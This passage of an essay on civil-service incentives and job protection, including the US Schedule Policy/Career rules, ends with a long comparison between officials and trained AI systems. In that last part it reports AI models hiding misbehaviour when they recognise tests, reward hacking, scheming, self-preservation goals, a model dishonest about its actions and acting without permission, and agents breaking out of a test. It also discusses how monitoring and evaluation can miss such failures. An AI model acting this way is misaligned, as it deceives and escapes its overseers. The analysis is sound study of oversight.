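The argument is weaker when the official can share in the gains, because a large enough bribe gives her a reason to keep quiet. Promotion by fellow officials can also entrench corruption if senior officials take bribes and promote juniors who join in. Even honest senior officials may favour people who share the agency's view of its mission over people who follow the government's view.

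### Promotion as a way of sorting staff

Promotion can also sort officials by how much they care about policy. *Public Sector Personnel Economics* (Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis 2016) starts from the slackers and zealots of Gailmard and Patty's model, but lets the agency reward expertise. A recruit starts as a clerk. If she learns enough to pass an evaluation, she becomes a manager and can propose policy projects, which her politically appointed boss accepts or rejects.

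In a made-up example, promotion brings extra pay worth 5 to anyone, and the policy work is worth another 4 to a zealot. Passing the evaluation takes 7 units of study. A slacker won't study that much for 5, but a zealot will for 9, so only zealots become managers, and the agency doesn't have to identify them beforehand.

Political interference can undo this. If the boss rejects so many projects that a zealot values the policy work at only 1, promotion is worth 6 and nobody studies for it. In the model, agencies with more political interference set lower promotion standards, and their staff acquire less expertise and put less effort into policy. Cameron and colleagues conclude that even well-designed personnel rules can't remove the trade-off between political control and expertise.

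Sorting works differently where officials learn skills that private employers want. Slackers then study too, because private employers will pay for what they learn, and the agency's problem is keeping the zealots after promotion. Cameron and colleagues illustrate this with two bureaus of the US Treasury. In 2011, 8.7 per cent of staff left the bureau that regulates banks, compared with 4.6 per cent at the bureau that manages government debt. Many of those who left the bank regulator did so in their first ten years, around the time when examiners take a demanding professional exam.

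These figures fit the model but don't test it. The banking bureau also paid much more. Among staff with 20 to 25 years' service, 38 per cent earned over 150,000 dollars there, against 8 per cent at the debt bureau. Turnover doesn't show whether those who left cared less about policy than those who stayed.

### Why comparisons can mislead

If countries that hire by examination have less corruption, the exams may not be the cause. Politicians who profit from handing out jobs have good reason to block exams, so honest governments are more likely to introduce them.

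Suppose exams have no effect, but eight of ten honest governments adopt them and only two of ten corrupt ones do. Eight of the ten countries with exams would then have honest governments, compared with two of the ten without. A researcher relying on this comparison would wrongly conclude that exams raise the share of honest governments from 20 to 80 per cent. Countries also tend to adopt exams, tenure and internal promotion together, so even when the combination works, it is hard to tell which of them matters.

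A law that reaches some offices before others allows a better comparison. The Pendleton Act of 1883, which introduced competitive examinations into the American federal government, applied at first to larger post offices and customs offices. Suppose delivery errors fell from 10 to 7 per thousand letters at the larger post offices and from 10 to 9 at the smaller ones over the same years. If errors would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the law, then the law reduced errors by 2 per thousand letters.

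Even that wouldn't show why errors fell. The exams might have brought in abler clerks, let experienced clerks keep their jobs after an election, or freed clerks from campaigning for the party that had hired them. A researcher could separate the first explanation from the other two by checking whether clerks hired before the exams also made fewer errors. If they did, better recruitment can't be the whole explanation.

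A change of minister offers another test, because an official may have a personal connection to one minister but not the next. If she does worse work while her friend is in office and improves after he leaves, her character and ability can't explain the change, since she is the same person. She may have worked less because her friend protected her from punishment. A patron can reduce an official's fear of punishment as well as increase it, and his departure could make her work harder even if nobody else supervised her more closely.

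### The case against protection

Job protection makes officials harder to punish for idleness as well as for refusing a favour. *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, cites surveys of federal managers to make this case. Barely two-fifths of supervisors believed they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believed they could remove one for seriously poor performance. Two-thirds of senior executives said their agencies rarely or never reassigned or dismissed managers who performed badly.

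These are supervisors' beliefs, and some supervisors may never have tried to remove anyone. But the beliefs matter for deterrence, because staff have little to fear if they have noticed that supervisors rarely try. If supervisors who think they could remove an underperformer try half the time, only about one in eight serious underperformers will face an attempt, however strong the legal case against the others.

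The order also makes a democratic argument, much like Finer's, that an elected president needs to be able to remove people who do influential jobs badly. New York's police slowdown, if it was deliberate, shows how protected staff can act against politicians they dislike.

A minister who can dismiss an idle official can also dismiss one who objects to something unlawful, so the threat that makes officials work harder is also likely to keep them quiet. He can also see an objection much more easily than idleness. Suppose dismissal costs an official a year's pay, about 220 working days. If she has a 2 per cent chance of being caught and dismissed when she skips a check, her expected loss is a little over four days' pay, which is enough to make her do most checks. But if she objects to his face and he punishes objections, she can expect to lose the whole year's pay.

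The Brazilian survey is some evidence against this worry, since officials who felt they could easily be dismissed were less willing to sabotage a policy but no less willing to object to it. If they behaved that way in practice, weaker protection would reduce secret resistance without reducing open disagreement, which is close to what a democratic government should want. But officials risk nothing by saying on a questionnaire that they would object, so they may be less willing to do it at work.

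### Schedule Policy/Career

The United States is now removing protection from some career officials while formally keeping merit hiring. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) recounts that President Trump created a category for these officials in 2020 as Schedule F. President Biden revoked it in 2021, and Trump restored it as Schedule Policy/Career on his first day back in office in January 2025. It covers career jobs that involve making, shaping or advocating policy, or related confidential work.

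The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the federal government's personnel rules, published the final rule in February 2026. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) reports that about 94 per cent of the comments on the earlier proposal opposed it. This figure is a poor measure of public opinion because the people whose jobs were at stake had the most reason to comment.

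The rule took effect in March but transferred no one by itself, because it left the choice of positions to the president. He made the first transfers by an order on 3 June. Kupor (2026), in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, told agencies that people in the listed jobs had changed status on that date. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026) put the number of positions at nearly 8,000, below OPM's earlier estimate of up to 50,000.

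More conversions may follow. Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that the department was looking for more jobs to convert in August. The same month, Wagner (2026) reported in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* that other agencies had begun to advertise vacancies in the new category or mark them for it.

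| | Most career officials | Schedule Policy/Career |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | On merit | On merit |
| Dismissal | Notice, and an appeal to an independent board | At will, with no appeal to the board |
| Complaints of political or whistleblower retaliation | An independent office investigates | The employing agency handles them |

The June order also told agencies to set aside a separate bonus pool for outstanding work by these employees. The government is trying to strengthen both rewards and penalties for people whose work is among the hardest to measure. If their political superiors decide what counts as outstanding, officials could earn a bonus for agreeing with them as easily as for doing skilled work.

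OPM (2026) says the new category doesn't permit political dismissals. It says the bans on political discrimination and on retaliation against whistleblowers still apply, but that the agencies, rather than the Office of Special Counsel, will enforce them. Opponents see this as the main weakness. The National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), an opinion article, points out that the official who judges a complaint may be a presidential appointee who reports to the head of the agency it concerns. The health clinics in Udaipur showed that a rule does little when the person responsible for enforcing it has no reason to do so.

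Opponents also expect the change to politicise the workforce and erode agencies' capacity, as Lawfare's *The Return of Schedule F* argued in 2025. The model by Cameron and colleagues gives one reason to expect a loss of expertise, but it concerns a boss who overrules his staff's projects, which appointees could already do before 2026. Easier dismissal would add to that loss mainly by making it riskier for staff to invest years in one agency.

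### The fight in the courts

The legal dispute is partly about what Congress meant. Federal law already denied the usual appeal rights to people whose jobs have a "policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character". Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress wrote this exception for political appointees, so the president can't use it to strip career staff of their protections. The government reads it as covering career staff with influence over policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government's guidance has counted even work such as viewing or circulating unpublished policy proposals.

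Another question is how closely judges may examine the president's reasons. The law allows him to make "necessary" exceptions to the normal hiring system, and in an earlier case an appeals court struck down a reclassification because OPM hadn't justified it. OPM says it has explained this one at length. It has also arranged for the president to make the transfers himself, and he isn't an "agency" under the law that normally lets courts review such decisions.

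In its rule, OPM also makes a constitutional argument. It interprets a Supreme Court decision to mean that Congress has little power to shield constitutional officers from the president, and says that current protections cover some such officers. Federal judge Jesse Furman rejected a related argument in October 2026, in a case about other dismissals. Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reports that Furman thought accepting that civil-service law usurps presidential power would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system.

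Schedule Policy/Career was still in force at the end of October 2026. In the case Protect Democracy is bringing for two organisations, the government asked the court in August to dismiss the claim, and the organisations filed their opposition on 23 October. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* lists no decision on that request up to 29 October. A group of unions is pursuing a separate case in Maryland.

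From 2025, OPM had agencies ask applicants for ordinary career jobs to write an essay on how they would advance the president's policies. The jobs ranged from crane operator to nuclear materials courier, according to Anews' *US judge blocks Trump administrations loyalty question for job applicants* (2026). OPM called the essay optional and said agencies couldn't base hiring decisions on political beliefs. On 11 September 2026, a judge blocked the essay question, finding that it probably violated applicants' freedom of speech. According to AFGE, one of the unions that sued, OPM has since replaced the question and told agencies to ignore the old answers.

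Applicants could probably fake the essay as easily as a questionnaire on motivation. It may have worked better as a way to discourage opponents from applying. But when an agency is hiring a crane operator, whose politics hardly affect the work, discouraging opponents would gain it nothing and leave it fewer skilled people to choose from.

### Motives or fear

Protection from dismissal mainly changes whom officials must fear. It removes the minister's strongest threat but not those of auditors, courts and colleagues, and it doesn't make officials care more about the job. Separating the careers of ministers and officials has much the same effect, but it also makes ministers fear officials. Examinations can change both who becomes an official and whom officials depend on, so a fall in corruption after an exam reform doesn't show that the new recruits are more honest.

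Schedule Policy/Career is an imperfect test of how job protection affects officials' work. It removes protection from people who already have their jobs, so recruitment couldn't explain a change in their work after June 2026, at least at first. But the government chose these positions for their influence over policy, so officials in other jobs are a poor comparison. The people most worried about dismissal may also leave early, which would change the workforce's motives as well as its fears. And a department whose staff had stopped objecting might look more efficient for some time before anyone discovered the mistakes they would have pointed out.

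## What the comparison with trained AI systems can support

Government offices have started giving some of their work to AI systems. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact.

Suppose an AI system takes over our caseworker's files. Its developer first trained it on a vast amount of text, then used reinforcement learning, which means scoring the system's attempts at tasks and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Training leaves the system with dispositions, or lasting tendencies to behave in certain ways. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system do what people intend.

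Someone impressed by Brehm and Gates's findings might hope that good dispositions will keep such a system in line, as they seem to do for many officials. The argument would run like this:

1. Officials comply mostly because of their own motives, and much less because of monitoring and sanctions.
2. The dispositions that training gives an AI system are like those motives in the ways that matter.
3. So AI safety should rest more on dispositions than on oversight.

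The first premise holds for some officials in some jobs, though even the Udaipur teachers responded strongly to a small fine. The evidence is also better on how hard officials work than on what they work toward. Everyone in these studies worked under some oversight. A caseworker whose supervisor rarely checks her files still has colleagues, auditors and claimants who can complain. The research therefore supports the claim that a little more supervision often achieves little, but not the stronger claim that an office could do without supervision.

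Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow without some idea of how much harm the remaining failures would do. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year. Its staff get 9,900 right without supervision, and oversight corrects 90 of the other 100, so motives account for 99 per cent of the correct decisions. If each mistake costs 100 dollars, oversight saves 9,000 dollars a year and may not be worth an inspector's salary. If one of the 90 mistakes would have cost 10 million dollars, the office needs the inspector, although motives still account for 99 per cent of its correct decisions.

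### What economists and lawyers have made of the comparison

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the alignment problem with the problem of writing contracts. A farmer's contract to supply peas may not cover what happens if the peas are rotten, and most contracts between people have similar gaps. Friedrich had made much the same point about statutes. In both cases, what happens in the gaps depends partly on the agent's dispositions.

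The economist Robin Hanson used the comparison to argue for optimism. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which AI systems that seek influence gradually acquire it, until people lose control. Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse* that this fear doesn't fit the large economic literature on how agents fail their principals. Economists measure such failures by agency rents, the gains an agent makes because the principal can't monitor her perfectly, such as an hour's pay for a check that the caseworker skipped. In most models these rents are modest. Stuart Armstrong answered in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that human agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions being able to catch and punish AI systems.

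In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed the research and consulted economists to see who was right. Christiano told them that his scenario didn't need unusually large agency rents, and that the main loss would come later, when AI systems used the influence they had built up. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer. Measures of agency rents don't include the harm from the shooting.

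They also found that the models rarely describe the situation people worry about. Most assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take and that courts will enforce the contract. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Small changes in a model's assumptions can also change its results. They concluded that findings about human agents "don't transfer easily" to AI.

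Hanson objected in the comments that any theory's assumptions are sometimes wrong, and that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show it. He is right that simplified models can be useful. But the second premise is that trained dispositions resemble officials' motives in a specific way, and general faith in agency theory isn't evidence for that.

The models in the earlier sections have the limits that Carlier and Davidson describe. Gailmard and Patty's zealot knows more than the legislature, but the legislature understands what she could do with her knowledge, so it can limit her discretion to match. A principal can't set the right limit if it hasn't thought of the most harmful thing an agent could do.

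More recent writers accept the comparison but are less hopeful about the usual remedies. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. Scheming combines hidden information with conflicting aims, a combination economists have studied for decades. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses economics and agency law to describe systems that carry out long tasks with little human involvement. He warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work well on systems that act very fast, at a huge scale, and for reasons people can't interpret.

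### Where the dispositions come from

Economists usually take an agent's goals as given and ask how to reward her, but AI developers have to give an AI system its goals. Korinek and Balwit (2022) argue in *Aligned with Whom* that this difference is smaller than it looks, because parents and military leaders also "reprogram" people. The Forest Service tried to do the same with its rangers.

Agencies seem to have limited power to change people, however, judging by Oberfield's recruits and the new police officers in Florida. A developer has far more influence over a model, but can still go wrong at any of three steps that Korinek and Balwit distinguish: working out its own goal, conveying that goal to the model, and getting the model to turn it into the right actions.

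A caseworker also has a life outside the office, with friends, neighbours and perhaps a brother who once claimed the benefit she administers. If her supervisor sets a foolish target, she may cut corners to meet it, but she still knows what a proper check is and can go back to making one when the target is dropped. A model has already learned from a great deal of human writing when reinforcement learning begins. But it has no life outside training, and the scoring changes the disposition itself.

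In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI tells developers to avoid rewarding "reward hacks", in which a system gets a high score by some unintended route (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). The danger resembles the multitasking problem, but it lasts longer. In Besley and Ghatak's first model, an official keeps her own motivation when the bonus stops, whereas in reinforcement learning, scores help to form the system's later disposition. The experiments on whether rewards crowd out people's motives therefore provide little evidence about how rewards affect a model in training.

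### One flaw in many copies

Suppose each of 100 caseworkers has a 2 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw, such as a willingness to falsify records under pressure. If the flaws are independent, the office would have about two such people on average, and the chance of having more than ten is below one in 100,000. Now suppose the office uses 100 copies of one AI system, which also has a 2 per cent chance of the flaw.

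| | 100 caseworkers | 100 copies of one system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number with the flaw | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that none has it | 13% | 98% |
| Chance that all have it | Practically zero | 2% |

The average rate of dishonesty is the same in both cases, but an office of 100 caseworkers can survive two dishonest ones, especially since the other 98 may notice them. When every copy of an AI system has the flaw, there are no unaffected copies to notice it.

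The contrast between officials and copies of a model is less stark in practice. Officials share training and habits, as the Dallas recruits did with their trainers, and copies of a model meet different cases and don't respond identically each time. Still, the copies' common origin makes it much harder to treat one copy's good behaviour as independent evidence about another's.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, think variety among officials has a value of its own. They draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials with different moral outlooks correct and complement one another. Some will question an instruction or blow the whistle when others wouldn't. Schmitz and Bryson object to counting AI systems as if they were staff, but they think the danger of replacing people with AI may be greater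 than such a count suggests, because an office that does so may also lose the staff and knowledge it needs in a crisis.

Copying makes flaws in AI systems easier to correct, but only once somebody has found them. A developer can then retrain one model and replace every copy, while a police department has to retrain its officers one by one.

### No career to lose

According to Schmitz and Bryson, bureaucracies depend on officials' "responsiveness to penalty". Officials value their rank, their family's security, and the years they would lose to a prison sentence. An AI system has no pension or professional reputation to lose, so it is hard to say what the penalty, *L*, in the shirking condition would be.

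If threats have no effect, compliance has to come entirely from *m*, the agent's own motivation. This doesn't strengthen the case for dispositions, because needing a system to have good dispositions is not evidence that it has them.

Officials respond to monitoring mainly because they expect a penalty. Monitoring an AI system can be useful even if the system doesn't respond to threats, because a developer who sees it doing something harmful can stop it and later retrain it. Brehm and Gates's findings about weak penalties therefore don't show that monitoring an AI system would be a waste of effort.

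The practical limits on watching are different too. The supervisor in the earlier example could redo only ten files out of 200. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal use in which they have tools. The effectiveness of this monitoring depends on how reliably a monitor can recognise bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and OpenAI says it evaluates that reliability separately.

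Some AI systems may have something to lose. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites evidence that AI agents can acquire goals such as self-preservation, and Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could take the place of a wage in economic models. If so, the threat of shutdown might deter bad behaviour. It would also give the system a reason to hide what it had done, just as the threat of lost pay gave the Udaipur nurses a reason to claim exemptions.

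### Judging dispositions from tests

A clerk's clean record under steady audits may reflect devotion or fear of being caught, and job applicants can feign the motives an employer wants. AI developers face similar problems, because a model may behave differently when its situation looks like a test. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds for blocking models that do so too often.

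Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of situations that don't look like tests, and never in those that do. If it recognises 90 per cent of a developer's 1,000 tests as tests, the developer will see about 2 failures instead of 20 and estimate the rate at 0.2 per cent.

Rare failures are hard to find even if the model cannot distinguish tests from real use. A model that fails on average once in 3,300 cases has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure. At that rate, a caseworker who decides 500 claims a year would take more than six years on average to produce one failure, while a system that decides a million claims would produce about 300.

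Tests can also leave out failures that nobody thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company's staff began using a model built for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's alignment and its own monitoring, and then restored limited access.

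OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after testing caught problems with the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Such a system goes beyond what its principal authorised rather than shirking, so more effort would make its behaviour worse.

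The new model had also done worse on these measures than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. An office has some reason to trust a caseworker next year if it has known her for ten, but a government that has used an AI system for ten months may get a successor with the same name and different dispositions. Much of the earlier record will then be a poor guide to how the new system behaves.

### What a developer can do that an employer can't

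In other respects, a developer is far better placed than any employer. The company in Nagin and colleagues' study had to run a secret experiment for weeks to see how callers behaved without checks. A developer can give a model the same benefit claim thousands of times and change one detail, such as whether the instructions mention a later review. Nobody can do this with a caseworker, because she would remember the earlier claims. As long as the model doesn't recognise the test, the developer can come close to measuring *m* directly.

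ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let four independent evaluators work with its internal systems. Depending on the evaluation, they can get training data, source code and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model at different stages of training. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models during training, which is rather like examining an official's mind at every stage of her education. These arrangements are new and most of the results are still to come, so they don't yet show much about what evaluators can find with this access.

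Caputo thinks progress in alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and ways of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check might eventually allow kinds of verification that are "impossible with human administrators". He calls this the more speculative part of his argument.

If these methods of inspecting AI systems succeed, a government might one day have better grounds for trusting an AI system than a minister has for trusting his staff. Those grounds would come from the inspection, and studies of social workers and forest rangers would add almost nothing to them. Inspection is also a form of oversight, so a developer who relied on a system's dispositions because they had been inspected would be relying on earlier oversight.

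### How OpenAI says it combines the two

OpenAI says it relies on both a model's dispositions and oversight, in a balance that shifts as the model moves towards release. During training, it relies heavily on containment and monitoring, because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Once people are using the model for real work, it gives alignment more weight, along with other controls on the system. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. An agency that watches recruits closely during probation and then gives them more discretion follows a similar pattern.

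The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They call alignment training the first line of defence, followed by containment and monitoring. OpenAI describes these practices as steps towards a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, like those engineers make for aircraft. It concedes that an equally rigorous case for AI will be hard to make.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI now says the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on containment alone. It doesn't expect good intentions to be enough in more powerful systems either. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. OpenAI proposed that developers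 should have to show they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour before they build more powerful ones.

These are a company's statements about itself. According to ITPro, California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general says that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. He also accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety. ITPro doesn't report that a court has tested these claims, but they raise a problem familiar from Udaipur and Karnataka, where supervisors received accurate records of absence and did nothing. A developer that finds a flaw has to decide whether to delay a product, and delay costs money. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. It also cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing its training in September as a reason for common standards, which suggests that it doesn't want to depend on good motives every time, whether its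 own or its rivals'.

### Should AI staff refuse orders?

Part of the case for human officials is that they don't always obey. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, imagines a leader who wants to turn a regulator against his opponents while appearing to follow the law. The leader has to persuade many officers to read the rules selectively and give matching reasons, and any of them may object or leak. If the agency has been using an AI system for this work, he inherits something "far more obedient".

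If a scheme needs 20 officers and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of going along with it, the chance that all 20 do is only 12 per cent. If one AI system does the work of all 20 and has the same 90 per cent chance of going along, the scheme has a 90 per cent chance of getting the cooperation it needs.

Peterson's case is hypothetical and his results come from a formal model, so neither shows how often officials have stopped such schemes. But the conditions he worries about are becoming more common in the United States. Caputo points out that the government is cutting its expert staff and reducing their independence just as it adopts AI. In June 2026 the Supreme Court also overruled the precedent that had let Congress shield expert agencies from presidential removal.

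Korinek and Balwit distinguish between direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone it affects. A system with perfect direct alignment but no social alignment would carry out an unlawful order as readily as a lawful one. One answer is to train it to refuse unlawful orders. If the training worked, the leader in Peterson's example would face an obstacle in every office at once.

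He would also face it when his orders were lawful. A system that objected to 5 per cent of lawful orders, like the official in the earlier example, would wrongly refuse about 50,000 in every million. Because its mistakes come from one source, they could all affect the same policy and block it across the country. When an official risks her job by refusing, her superiors can at least tell that she takes the matter seriously. They can learn less from the refusal of a system that loses nothing by refusing.

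Finer would also have asked who decided what the system refuses. The developer largely decides this, and it is a private company that voters can't remove. Schmitz and Bryson note that AI systems may be biased towards their providers' interests. They would keep moral responsibility with people by maintaining clear lines of human accountability and ensuring staff can check whether an AI system is working correctly. They would also keep AI out of work where it weakens either faithful implementation of the law or the long-term stability that a civil service provides. On this view, officials should do the refusing, and a government has to employ enough of them, with enough discretion, for a refusal to matter.

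Open refusal by AI systems is compatible with that. A system could decline an apparently unlawful order, give its reason and pass the case to a person. It should not pretend to comply and then do the work badly, even in a good cause. The objections to secret resistance by officials also apply to AI systems. If a developer trained a system to deceive its superiors when it judged them wrong, the developer would find it very hard to tell justified deception from the kind its tests are meant to catch.

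If an AI system openly refused an order, a determined minister could overrule it or buy a more obliging system. If the law required a named official to sign each override, the minister would again need people willing to put their names to the order, and any of them could refuse or report him.
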